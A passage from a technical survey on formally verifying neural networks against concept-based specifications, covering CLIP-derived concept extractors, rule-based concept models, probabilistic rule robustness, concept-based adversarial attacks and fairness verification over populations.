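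To define "metallic", Mangal and colleagues write several captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", compute the text vector of each and take the average, q. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between q and the image vector z. It is hard to choose a cosine above which an image counts as "metallic", so their basic predicate compares two concepts. For example, wheels > wings is true of an image if its vector is closer in angle to "wheels" than to "wings". To express that an image contains a concept, they require that concept to be stronger than every concept on a list of irrelevant ones.

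Cosines are not linear, but the comparison is. Both sides of it contain the length of z, which cancels, leaving

z·(q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖) > 0.

So a definition in words becomes a half-space, the same kind of object as a trained linear classifier, except that its boundary comes from text instead of labelled examples.

This half-space lies in CLIP's space, but ResNet18, the network being verified, produces its own vectors. Encoding CLIP's image network in the formula as well would have seriously limited scaling, so the team instead fitted a map z ≈ Mw + d from ResNet18's vector w to CLIP's vector z, using 21,000 training images and no concept labels. On test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

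With this shortcut, CLIP still supplies the meaning of "wheels", but the concept values come from what ResNet18 computed about the picture. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 misclassifies as a ship. CLIP classifies it correctly when it processes the image itself, but also classifies it as a ship when given the mapped vector. The extractor therefore loses most of the independence that made a second model attractive, and is more like a classifier on ResNet18's last hidden layer than like CLIP.

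The team then tried to verify properties such as "if the network outputs truck, then wheels > wings". The concepts were 18 attributes that come with the image dataset, which has ten classes. Six attributes, including wheels and metallic, were relevant to trucks and twelve were not. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons. There were 522 comparisons across all classes, and the team kept those that held on more than 95% of training images. The solver took at most a few seconds per property because the formula included only ResNet18's final layer.

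Mangal and colleagues checked whether the properties held for every vector in a box, which they built from the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over a set of real images. When the box covered all images that the network classifies as trucks, the solver found violations, some of them large. Smaller boxes around groups of similar images did better, and different boxes satisfied different properties. Every property held in three boxes, but each of those contained only a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and compare their results to local robustness. They attribute many of the violations to vectors in the boxes that no real image would produce.

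Dankworth and Schwalbe raise a different objection, that words are ambiguous. They argue that similarity between texts and images can be imprecise when two terms differ only slightly in appearance, such as "circle" and "octagon". For traffic signs, that could mean confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. They did not measure this in CLIP, but the checks that Mangal and colleagues ran would probably have missed the problem. Those checks measured how often comparisons like wheels > wings hold on test images of trucks. Every comparison pairs an attribute that fits the class with one that doesn't, so two attributes that both fit trucks, such as "long" and "rectangular", are never compared. Even with these easier pairs, the concept "text" did poorly on trucks.

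Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only with respect to the meaning that the concept map gives to the predicates, and say they would not attempt it for a concept that CLIP represents badly. Anyone who uses this method to check a network relies on a general-purpose model that was trained without anyone deciding what counts as "metallic".

### What the supplier has to hand over

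Exact encoding requires the extractor's weights, because they appear as coefficients in the formula. Under VNN-LIB 2.0, the solver receives the model files together with the query. If a supplier offers its extractor only as an online service that returns "yes" or "no" for each picture, the extractor cannot be used in this kind of verification.

A supplier with trade secrets to protect could run the solver itself, but then the checking party has to trust the supplier's report as well as its extractor. The checking party could also train an imitation of the extractor on many answers from the online service. The proof would then apply only to the imitation, which may differ from the original on the unusual pictures that verification is supposed to cover.

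The developer and the supplier have to agree on a version of the operation set used by their model files. Files in the standard ONNX format follow a numbered set of operations, and Roy and colleagues specify that a solver should currently report an error if two files in a query use different numbers. A query describes each network only by a name and the type and shape of its inputs and outputs, and the user picks the actual files when starting the solver. This makes it easy to run the same property with extractors from two suppliers, but the query doesn't identify the extractor used in a proof, so the checking party should keep the model files too.

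Approaches that encode less of a network also need fewer of its weights. In the ResNet18 study, the formula did not include CLIP's weights. The team needed only the vectors CLIP produces for images and captions, which a supplier could provide without releasing the model.

| Source of the definition | Independence from the network under verification | Labels for the concept | Added to the formula | What the supplier discloses |
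|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | High, if data and architecture differ | A full training set | Every neuron of the extractor | All weights |
| Linear classifier on a hidden layer | Shares all layers up to that one | A small set | One inequality | w and b |
| Vision-language model, encoded directly | High | None | The whole image network | All weights of the image network, plus text vectors |
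| Vision-language model, through a fitted map | Meaning from outside, but values from the network's own vectors | None | The map and one inequality per comparison | Image and text vectors |

In the table, the definitions that are easy to encode tend to take their concept values from the network under verification, and the independent ones tend to require a second large network in the formula. With current solvers, a checker who wants an independent definition of a stop sign has to accept a small extractor, which is less likely to be a good one.

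### Checking only the rules above the concepts

Some models avoid the problem of size because they make their decisions from concepts. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier in which one neural network predicts concepts from the image and a second selects a rule from a learned list. The classifier then applies the selected rule to the predicted concepts. Each rule is a conjunction such as "red and not square". After training, the whole list becomes a formula of propositional logic, in which every variable is either true or false.

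Suppose that y stands for "decelerate", c₁ for "stop sign" and c₂ for "green light", and that the model has learned two rules, "stop sign" and "stop sign and no green light". With s₁ and s₂ recording which rule the model selects, the formula is

(exactly one of s₁, s₂) ∧ (y ↔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)).

A property holds if it follows from this formula. "The car decelerates only if there is a stop sign" follows because both rules contain c₁. This is true whichever rule the second network selects, so checking the property doesn't require knowing how that network works. "If there is a stop sign, the car decelerates" does not follow, because the model may select the second rule when it also detects a green light.

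In general, a property of the form "if c, then y" follows only if every selectable rule is either c alone or always true. It is much easier to prove what must hold whenever y is true. A developer could get around this limitation by training the model to predict "keep driving", since the stop-sign requirement then becomes "if the car keeps driving, then there is no stop sign".

Debot and colleagues verified a property of that easier kind on a collection of celebrity photographs, namely that if the model predicts that a person is bald, it does not predict wavy hair. The property holds because every rule for wavy hair that can ever be true includes "not bald". When there are few concepts, a simple program can check such properties by trying all combinations of truth values, and standard tools can check them when there are many. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical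 Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extended the approach to rules that derive some concepts from others, for example that black wings exclude white wings. A neural network still predicts the concepts at the start of each chain directly.

As Debot and colleagues emphasise, these proofs cover every image the model could receive. A supplier could permit them by disclosing the rules while keeping the neural networks secret. But the proofs apply to the concepts the model predicts, which may not match the image. If the model fails to predict that a bald man is bald, it may also predict that he has wavy hair, and the property still holds. The paper lists the celebrity photographs among the datasets whose concepts are hard to predict.

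If a separate extractor detects a stop sign that the steering network overlooks, the car's failure to brake violates the property, and the solver can return the image as a counterexample. In a rule-based model, however, the decision and the property use the same concept values, so when the model overlooks a sign, the property does not require the car to brake.

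## Robustness stated over concepts

A network is locally robust at an image if small changes to the image never change its answer. A specification that includes a concept extractor involves two networks whose answers could change and a rule that connects them, so "robust" can refer to at least three different properties. For example, a supplier's proof that an extractor is robust may establish something quite different from a developer's proof that a braking rule is robust.

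### Three properties with one name

As before, f is the network under verification, g is the concept extractor, x₀ is a fixed image and ε is the size of the permitted change. Write φ for a rule that connects concepts to decisions, such as "if there is a stop sign, brake". Each of these formulas has to hold for every image x with d(x₀, x) ≤ ε:

- *Concept stability:* g(x) = g(x₀).
- *Rule robustness:* φ(g(x), f(x)) is true.
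- *Decision robustness at fixed concepts:* if g(x) = g(x₀), then f(x) = f(x₀).

Concept stability is ordinary local robustness applied to the extractor and does not involve f. Rule robustness allows the outputs of both f and the extractor to change as long as they still satisfy the rule. Decision robustness at fixed concepts allows f's decision to change only when the extracted concepts also change.

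Take a photograph of a stop sign on which the extractor reports a sign and the car brakes gently. The rule requires braking but not a particular strength. Four slightly altered copies of the photograph might have these effects:

| Extractor reports | Car | Concept stability | Rule robustness | Decision robustness at fixed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Brakes hard | Holds | Holds | Violated |
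| Sign | Accelerates | Holds | Violated | Violated |
| No sign | Brakes gently | Violated | Holds | Holds |
| No sign | Accelerates | Violated | Holds | Holds |

Only concept stability rules out the dangerous case in the last row, where the car accelerates past a sign that is still in the picture. The rule still holds in that case because the extractor no longer detects the sign.

If g is stable around x₀ and f is robust in the ordinary sense, neither network's prediction changes, so a rule that holds at x₀ holds throughout the neighbourhood. A verifier can therefore prove rule robustness with a separate query for each network, instead of one formula containing both. This method fails if either prediction changes anywhere in the neighbourhood, even if the rule still holds there.

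### The probability that a rule holds

Many neuro-symbolic systems work with probabilities instead of a plain "yes" or "no". Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify a form of rule robustness for such systems. In their main example, two networks receive the same dashcam image. An object detector, which acts as the concept extractor, outputs the probability of a red light and of a car ahead. An action selector, the network under verification, outputs probabilities for accelerating and braking. The rule has two parts:

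red light or car ahead → brake
accelerate ↔ not brake

The probability that the rule holds is its *weighted model count*. To compute it, go through every assignment ω of true and false to the variables that satisfies φ, multiply the probabilities of the values in that assignment, and add up the products:

WMC(φ) = Σ over ω satisfying φ of [ Π p(v) for v true in ω × Π (1 − p(v)) for v false in ω ]

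Suppose the networks output 0.3 for accelerate, 0.7 for brake, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car ahead. Five of the sixteen true/false assignments satisfy the rule. In four, the car brakes and does not accelerate, and these cover every combination of red light and car ahead. In the fifth, it accelerates, and there is neither a red light nor a car ahead.

If all four variables are independent, the braking assignments contribute 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49, because the four combinations of light and car add up to 1. The fifth contributes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0072, for a total of about 0.497. But the polynomial that Manginas and colleagues print for this rule is

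p = (1 − p(car ahead)) × (1 − p(red light)) × p(accelerate) + p(brake),

which comes to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724.

The two results differ because the polynomial treats accelerating and braking as a single choice between the two. With independent variables, the car does both with probability 0.21 and neither with probability 0.21, and the rule forbids both outcomes. The action selector ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so these outcomes cannot occur and 0.724 is the correct probability for this system. The difference affects the verdict because Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if the probability of the rule stays above 0.5 throughout the neighbourhood, and 0.497 would fail even at the original image.

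The polynomial still treats the light, the car ahead and the action as independent given the image. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues call this the standard assumption in the field and argue that it often makes predictions overconfident.

A probability above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the car obeys the rule, either. Suppose the detector outputs 0.6 for a red light and 0 for a car ahead, and the action selector outputs 0.4 for brake and 0.6 for accelerate. If we take the most likely answers, there is a red light and the car accelerates, which breaks the rule. But the polynomial gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.64, so the image passes. The polynomial calculates how often the rule would hold if both networks sampled their answers from their output probabilities, whereas a real car would presumably take the most likely action. For this particular rule, a threshold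 of 0.75 would exclude such cases, because the polynomial stays below 0.75 whenever a light or a car has a probability above 0.5 and braking has one below 0.5.

### Compiling the rule into sums and products

With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so going through them all soon becomes impractical. Manginas and colleagues therefore use *knowledge compilation*, which converts the rule into a circuit once so that every later calculation is quick. The compiler first writes the rule as a logical circuit of "and", "or" and "not". Multiplication then replaces "and", addition replaces "or", and 1 − p replaces "not".

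This replacement works only for some ways of writing a formula. Applied directly to "red light or car ahead", it gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which exceeds 1 because the case with both a red light and a car is counted twice. The compiler has to rewrite the formula with mutually exclusive alternatives, as in "red light, or no red light and a car ahead". This gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, the correct value for independent variables. The parts joined by "and" must also share no variables. Manginas and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams, a type of circuit with these properties. Compiling a complicated rule can take a long time, but afterwards one pass through the circuit gives the probability.

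The circuit is ordinary arithmetic, so it can be added to the networks as a few extra layers. It takes the outputs of the detector and the action selector as inputs, making the whole system one computational graph whose single output is the probability that the rule holds. Manginas and colleagues export this graph in the ONNX format and pass it to auto_LiRPA, an existing tool for computing bounds, which propagates intervals from the pixels through both networks and the circuit.

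To illustrate the last part of that calculation, suppose that small changes to the image move each probability in the example by at most 0.1. The probability of a red light then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, that of a car ahead between 0.7 and 0.9, that of accelerate between 0.2 and 0.4, and that of brake between 0.6 and 0.8. The product (1 − p(car ahead)) × (1 − p(red light)) lies between 0.03 and 0.15. Multiplying by the accelerate interval gives 0.006 to 0.06, and adding the brake interval gives 0.606 to 0.86. The lower end is above 0.5, so the image counts as robust.

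These bounds are slightly too wide. The lower bound combines a brake probability of 0.6 with an accelerate probability of 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. Enforcing this constraint narrows the range to 0.612 to 0.83. In larger circuits, the same variable often appears in several places, which widens the bounds further.

### Why exact bounds are hard

Finding the circuit's exact minimum and maximum over the input intervals would avoid that extra widening. The circuit's polynomial is *multilinear*, meaning it is a straight line in each variable when the others are fixed. A straight line over an interval takes its lowest and highest values at the ends, so the exact bounds occur at corners, where every probability is at one end of its interval. Four probabilities have 16 corners, and n probabilities have 2ⁿ.

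Manginas and colleagues show that computing exact bounds in this way is NP^#P-hard if the rule has not been compiled. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, and weighted model counting is at least as hard as any of them. NP^#P contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could also get the answer to any #P problem in a single step. The NP part comes from the search over corners, and the #P part from the weighted model count at each corner. Compiling the rule makes each count fast, but the search is still NP-hard and must be repeated for every image.

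The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, replaces the hardness claim with the more precise claim that a yes/no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete. PP includes problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to NP^PP and is as hard as any problem in that class.

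### Digit sums and dashcam images

To find out how much precision the intervals cost, Manginas and colleagues used a task in which the rule can grow while the network stays the same. A network with 98% accuracy reads several handwritten digits, and a circuit calculates the probability of each possible sum. More digits mean more ways to reach a sum and thus a larger circuit. They compared intervals throughout with a hybrid method that uses intervals for the network and the optimisation program Gurobi for exact bounds on the circuit. With ε = 0.001, the two methods proved these shares of the test cases robust:

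| Digits | Intervals throughout | Exact bounds in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Using intervals in the circuit lowers the share of sums counted as robust by less than two percentage points, even with five digits. Much of the decline down the table comes from misread digits, because only correct sums can count as robust. A network that reads 98% of digits correctly gets two right about 96% of the time and five right only about 90% of the time.

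The hybrid method became much slower as the circuit grew. With ε = 0.01 and five or six digits, it did not finish any case within 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used only one. Marabou, the exact solver that Xie and colleagues built on, could not handle the full system because it does not support operations such as the softmax. On the digit network alone, it averaged 314 seconds per image, several orders of magnitude longer than the interval method needed for the whole system.

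This is good evidence that intervals are acceptable for propagating bounds through the circuit. It is weaker evidence that they are acceptable for the networks, since both methods in the table use intervals there. Plain intervals are also the crudest kind of bound, and the experiments did not include a tool that combines linear bounds with splitting, as the best verifiers now do.

The dashcam experiment used ROAD-R, a set of 22 videos filmed from a self-driving car. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept those that satisfied the rule, meaning that the car was either moving forward with no red light and no stopped car in front, or standing still with at least one of them. This left 3,143 frames of 240 × 320 pixels. The detector and the action selector, each with six layers, reached 97.2% and 96.3% accuracy on the test frames. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per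 frame, whatever the size of ε.

Manginas and colleagues don't state how they scale pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, one step on a 256-level scale is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the results look like this:

| ε | Share of one grey level | Frames proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.3% | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 1.3% | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 2.6% | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 13% | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0% |

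On this scale, the largest ε is about a quarter of a grey level. Other common scalings spread the pixel values over a wider range, which would make the permitted changes even smaller. Two different images with 256 levels per colour differ by at least one full level somewhere, so none of these neighbourhoods contains a second such image at the network's resolution. Resizing a photograph can produce values in between, but nobody could see the difference. *NeuroShield* (2026), a paper on defending traffic-sign classifiers with rules about shape and colour, calls 8/255 a standard size for attacks, which is eight grey levels, or about 31 times the largest ε in the table.

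The high figure in the first row also doesn't show that the networks detect red lights. Suppose both networks miss a red light. The detector outputs 0.05 for a light and 0.05 for a car, and the action selector outputs 0.95 for accelerate. The polynomial then gives the rule a probability of about 0.91. A car that always brakes would satisfy the rule on every frame, even if it never detected a red light.

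The 0% in the last row means that the method proved nothing at that ε, not that it found violations. Manginas and colleagues attribute most of the accumulated looseness in the bounds to the networks, because the circuit for this rule is small. They expect tighter bounds to help, along with *certified training*, which trains a network to be easier to verify.

### Searching for violations

Whether the rule actually breaks on a nearby image is a question for a search. Dankworth and colleagues define a *concept-based property attack* on a rule φ at an image x₀ as the following problem:

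find the smallest change δ such that φ(g(x₀ + δ), f(x₀ + δ)) is false.

If δ is no larger than ε, a solution is a counterexample to rule robustness. The extractor g here consists of linear classifiers on hidden layers of f. An efficient search requires information about which small changes to the image bring it closer to a violation, and a rule that is simply true or false doesn't provide it. Dankworth and colleagues therefore use fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. In the version they use for images, the value of "a and b" is the smaller of the two values, and the value of "not a" is 1 − a. For example, if "red" is 0.9 and "octagonal" is 0.7, "red and octagonal" is 0.7.

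The whole rule then has a numerical truth value that standard attack methods can lower. The main experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes all pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the value most, and moves the image back whenever it gets too far from the original. These experiments fix ε at 0.3 rather than minimising it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 76 grey levels, 300 times the largest ε in the dashcam study.

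A violation found by search is a definite counterexample for that f and g, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Search also scales better than proof; Dankworth and colleagues used it to attack networks as large as VGG-16.

They prove that violations of such a rule form a subset of ordinary misclassifications. Write α for a combination of concepts and l for a class. To violate "if α, then l", the extractor must report α and the network must fail to report l. An ordinary attack on l has to achieve only the second part. The set of violating outputs is therefore the same size or smaller:

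Y⁻(α → l) ⊆ Y⁻(l).

For example, a change that hides the red colour of a stop sign may stop the network from recognising the sign. This is a successful ordinary attack, but it doesn't violate "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", because the extractor no longer detects red. Excluding such cases leaves fewer counterexamples, which can make one harder to find. Dankworth and colleagues describe this as a reduced search space, but it is the set of counterexamples that shrinks.

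The theorem also covers rules that forbid a class, such as "if not octagonal, then not stop sign". For these rules, it compares an attack on the rule with an ordinary attack that aims to make the network output "stop sign". If the starting image is a real stop sign, the network already outputs that class, so the ordinary attack doesn't need to change the image. An attack on the rule can still find an altered image that the network classifies as a stop sign but in which the extractor no longer detects an octagon. A standard robustness check would miss this violation because the class hasn't changed.

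### Retraining on the violations

Developers often make networks more robust by training them further on successful attacks. Dankworth and colleagues compared ordinary attacks with attacks on rules as training data, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They tested five architectures on handwritten digits, on traffic signs, and on traffic signs with a planted shortcut. The shortcut was a 5 × 5 pixel square at the left edge, coloured differently for each class, so that a network could learn the colour and ignore the sign.

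The planted shortcut is the most interesting case because a rule about shapes and symbols should help a network unlearn it. The table gives F1 scores on the original data, averaged over five runs. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Architecture | No retraining | Ordinary attacks | Attacks on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
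| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Dankworth and colleagues report a significant advantage for attacks on rules in the larger models, but this claim seems too strong because nearly all of the improvement also appears with ordinary attacks. The extra gain exceeds the variation between runs only for the vision transformer. As a control, they trained on images altered to satisfy the rules better, and the results were about the same as with ordinary attacks. They did not run a control with extra training on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much the attacks contributed.

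On ordinary traffic signs under ordinary attack, retraining on rule violations raised F1 from 0–0.114 to 0.664–0.938. Retraining on ordinary attacks gave a higher F1 for every architecture, but the margin varied widely. F1 was 0.943 against 0.938 for VGG-16 and 0.866 against 0.689 for the vision transformer.

Dankworth and colleagues also tried the idea on a small language model that looks for security flaws in code. Its F1 fell from 0.569 to 0.423 after retraining on ordinary attacks, but was 0.587 after retraining on rule violations. They found about 27,000 altered programs per run that changed the model's answer, but only about 2,500 that changed whether the rule held, which fits the theorem.

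*NeuroShield* reports a larger benefit from building rules into the training objective. On traffic signs, this raised accuracy under two kinds of attack by 18.1% and 17.35% compared with ordinary adversarial training. However, these gains do not measure rule robustness, because a network can become more accurate under attack without following the rules more closely.

### Wrong concept or wrong decision

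A successful attack on the property "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" doesn't show whether the network or the extractor is wrong, and neither does a solver's counterexample. Dankworth and colleagues point out that the network may have missed a real stop sign, the extractor may have reported "red" for a sign that the attack turned grey, or both.

The original image often helps to decide whether the network's decision or the extractor's concepts are wrong. Suppose a person has confirmed what the original shows, and the change is too small to alter that. If the original shows a stop sign and the extractor still outputs red and octagonal for the altered image, but the network no longer classifies it as a stop sign, the decision is wrong. If the original shows a blue circle and the extractor now outputs red and octagonal, the concepts are wrong. This reasoning is less reliable with changes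 of up to 76 grey levels, because the attack may have changed the sign's colour, so someone has to look at the altered image too.

In their earlier position paper, Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest attacking the class, the concepts and the rule separately and comparing the results. They expect the concepts to be the easiest target because the classifiers that detect them are imperfect. If tiny changes flip the concepts but only large changes break the rule while leaving the concepts intact, the extractor is the more fragile part.

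The classifiers in the 2026 experiments performed much worse on symbols than on colours and shapes. Dankworth and colleagues tested them on synthetic signs that combined shapes, colours and symbols at random, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. Before retraining, the colour and shape classifiers had average F1 scores of at least 0.98 on every architecture. The averages for symbols, such as the word "STOP" or the number on a speed limit sign, ranged from 0.223 on the vision transformer to 0.653 on VGG-16. The rule for stop signs requires the "STOP" symbol as well as the shape and colour, so many of its violations could simply be mistakes by the symbol classifier.

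When Dankworth and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on rule violations, they kept the concept classifiers fixed while the layers beneath them changed, a risk that the position paper had pointed out. The F1 score of the "STOP" classifier fell from 0.904 to 0.018, while the share of rules that the network satisfied on the original traffic signs rose from 0.910 to 0.956. Dankworth and colleagues warn that vacuously true rules also count as satisfied, which probably explains part of the rise.

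## Fairness stated over concepts, and the population it refers to

Fairness compares people rather than nearly identical images, as local robustness does, so a fairness specification has to define who belongs to which group and, under some definitions, how common each kind of person is. In a table of loan applicants, a column records each person's group, and past records can stand in for the population. For photographs or application letters, group membership and the population distribution usually both have to come from trained models.

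### Equal rates and equal treatment

*Demographic parity* compares groups. It requires the approval rate of a disadvantaged group to be close to everyone else's:

P(f(x) = yes | x in the group) / P(f(x) = yes | x not in the group) ≥ γ.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives 0.8 as a common choice for γ. At that value, a bank that approves 60% of men has to approve at least 48% of women.

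The probabilities refer to a distribution over applicants, which the weights of f do not contain. For example, if a network approves every credit score above some cut-off, its approval rate for each group depends on how scores are distributed in that group. The specification therefore needs a *population model*, a probability distribution over inputs and group membership.

*Individual fairness* compares pairs of people and requires that similar people receive the same decision. If S(x, x′) means that x and x′ are similar, the property is that for all x and x′,

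S(x, x′) implies f(x) = f(x′).

The loan property in the first section is the special case where two applicants are similar if they differ only in the sensitive feature. This definition needs no population model because it covers every pair, however rare. But no single run of f can violate it, so a verifier has to check two runs together. It does this by *self-composition*, which means copying the constraints for f, renaming every variable in the copy, and putting both copies into one formula. This doubles the number of neurons the solver has to handle.

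Boetius and colleagues point out that a developer can satisfy the loan property trivially by withholding the sensitive feature from the network. Two applicants who differ only in sex then produce identical inputs. Approval rates can still differ between the sexes because salary and other features carry information about sex.

### When the group is not a column

No pixel in a photograph records a person's age or skin tone, and no word in a letter of application has to state the writer's sex. If a concept extractor g reports 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, demographic parity becomes

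P(f(x) = yes | g(x) = 1) / P(f(x) = yes | g(x) = 0) ≥ γ.

The population model is now a distribution over photographs or letters, and the property compares people g assigns to the group with people it doesn't. Wrong assignments can change both rates, so the ratio between g's groups can differ from the ratio between the real groups.

Researchers who measure fairness on data already work with such substitutes. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes how they infer missing group labels from location or behaviour and accept some error. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) treats fairness estimates based on a proxy model as noisy and adds a step to calibrate them. A proof of parity over g is subject to the same kind of error but has no calibration step, so the checking party would have to choose a stricter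 γ to allow for it.

For individual fairness, suppose the extractor reports k concepts and the first is the sensitive one. The natural translation of the loan property is that for all x and x′,

g₁(x) ≠ g₁(x′) and gⱼ(x) = gⱼ(x′) for every j > 1 together imply f(x) = f(x′).

Fairness over concepts is a much stronger requirement than fairness over the columns of a loan table. The table's remaining columns contain everything else the network receives about the applicant, but the remaining concepts contain only what the supplier chose to extract from the photograph. Take two photographs x and y for which the extractor gives the same values on all k concepts, and a third photograph z that differs from them only in the sensitive concept. The property requires f(x) = f(z) and f(y) = f(z), and hence f(x) = f(y). Wherever such a z exists, f must ignore everything the extractor leaves out. For example,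 a network that rejects blurred passport photographs would fail unless blur is one of the concepts. Adding concepts loosens this restriction, but it also leaves fewer pairs of photographs that differ only in the sensitive concept, and with hardly any such pairs the property is close to vacuous.

If the extractor never reports the group, this property is true for every f. Parity is a little safer in that case, because computing the approval rate of an empty group means dividing by zero, an error someone would notice.

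### Similar faces from a generative model

A different way to define similarity is to generate the similar people. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use Glow, an invertible network that converts a photograph into a list of numbers, its latent code, and converts codes back into photographs. For pale skin, they average the codes of photographs with that label, subtract the average code of the others, and call the difference a. If z is the code of a photograph x, the people similar to x are the faces with codes

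z + t·a, for every t between −1 and 1.

This is a complicated curve in pixel space but a straight line segment in the latent space. Peychev and colleagues treat the generative model, the direction a and the range of t as part of the specification. A "data regulator" sets the specification and so has the role of the supplier.

Their method trains a network to give all points of the segment similar internal representations, then certifies the result with *randomised smoothing*. Smoothing adds random noise to a network's input many times and combines the results, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability (here at least 98.9% per image). On celebrity photographs, with smile detection as the task and pale skin as the sensitive attribute, they certified 98.0% of 312 test images, compared with 0.6% for a network with ordinary training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 85.9% and 86.3%.

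The 0.6% mostly reflects failed proofs rather than unfair decisions. Peychev and colleagues compared the ordinary network's predictions at the two ends of the segment with its prediction on the original image, and all three were the same for 78.4% of the images.

The choice of direction also strongly affects how many images can be certified. In another experiment, they took a as the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier for pale skin. With ordinary training, the share of images they could certify rose from 0.6% to 34.0%. Only the definition of "the same person with different skin" had changed, and both versions move the code about equally far (11.5 and 10 units). One likely reason for the increase is that the difference of averages also picks up features correlated with pale skin in the photographs, such as hair colour or makeup.

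Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates depend heavily on the generative model and may not transfer to the real world. The certificate does not cover pairs of faces that people might consider similar but that the model does not place on the same segment.

### The probability mass of a formula

For demographic parity, a verifier has to compute probabilities over continuous quantities such as wages. Weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of true/false assignments, cannot do this alone. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, use a generalisation that replaces some of the adding with integration. Let Δ be a formula that mixes logic and linear inequalities, and let w be a weight function, normally a probability density. The *weighted model integral* is

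WMI(Δ, w) = Σ over μ of ∫ w(x) dx over the region of μ,

where μ runs through all consistent ways of making the individual conditions true or false so that Δ holds. Each μ describes a region with flat sides, and the sum is the probability mass of all inputs that satisfy Δ.

Suppose that an applicant has a credit score x between 0 and 1, and that half of all applicants belong to a group m. Within the group, scores have density 2(1 − x), so low scores are common. Among everyone else, they have density 2x. The network approves an application when ReLU(x − 0.5) is above 0. Parity requires four integrals:

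WMI(m) = ½ ∫ from 0 to 1 of 2(1 − x) dx = 1/2
WMI(m and yes) = ½ ∫ from ½ to 1 of 2(1 − x) dx = 1/8
WMI(not m) = ½ ∫ from 0 to 1 of 2x dx = 1/2
WMI(not m and yes) = ½ ∫ from ½ to 1 of 2x dx = 3/8

The approval rate is (1/8)/(1/2) = 25% in the group and (3/8)/(1/2) = 75% outside it. The parity ratio is 25/75, or one third, well below 0.8. If scores were spread evenly in both groups, the same network would have a ratio of 1.

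A larger network works the same way but has many more regions, because every on/off pattern that can occur contributes regions of its own.

The framework also makes individual fairness more realistic. If "similar" means that two scores differ by less than ε, no network that both approves and rejects applicants in the toy example can treat all similar pairs alike, because two applicants on either side of the cut-off can be arbitrarily close. Morettin and colleagues instead compute how often similar pairs receive the same decision. They apply self-composition to the population as well as the network, so x and x′ are independent draws from the same distribution. With evenly spread scores and ε = 0.1, pairs with |x − x′| < 0.1 occupy an area of 0.19 in the unit square, and the ones that receive different decisions occupy 0.01. Similar applicants therefore receive different decisions about 5%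 of the time. The drawback is that the integral has twice as many dimensions.

### A classifier that never saw sex

Morettin and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. Each person had a sex, weekly working hours, years of experience and an hourly wage, and the task was to predict whether their yearly income exceeded $35,000. The data came in an unbiased version, where wages did not depend on sex, and a biased version, where the generating formula lowered women's wages and raised men's. For each version, they drew 10,000 samples to train the classifier and another 10,000 to train the population model.

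The classifier was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of eight neurons. It received hours, experience and wage, but not sex. In both versions, it reached about 0.9 accuracy after around 300 passes through the data. Morettin and colleagues also computed several properties during training, and on the biased data the parity ratio fell sharply as accuracy rose.

Sex entered the calculation only through the population model, which described how sex, hours, experience and wage occur together. That model allowed the method to detect a difference that the loan property would have missed. Changing a person's sex while keeping the other features fixed never changes this network's output, so the network satisfies the loan property.

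More hours, more experience or a higher wage should raise the predicted score. Even the network trained on unbiased data violated this requirement for one of these inputs in about 20% of cases, although its accuracy was just as high.

The paper describes the computed probabilities as exact, which is true relative to its population model. The model is a density estimation tree, which divides the space of people into boxes and gives each box a constant density. The team set it to keep between 1,000 and 2,000 of the 10,000 samples in each box, so it should have had between five and ten boxes. The parity ratio was therefore exact only for a rather coarse model of the population.

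### From columns to extractors

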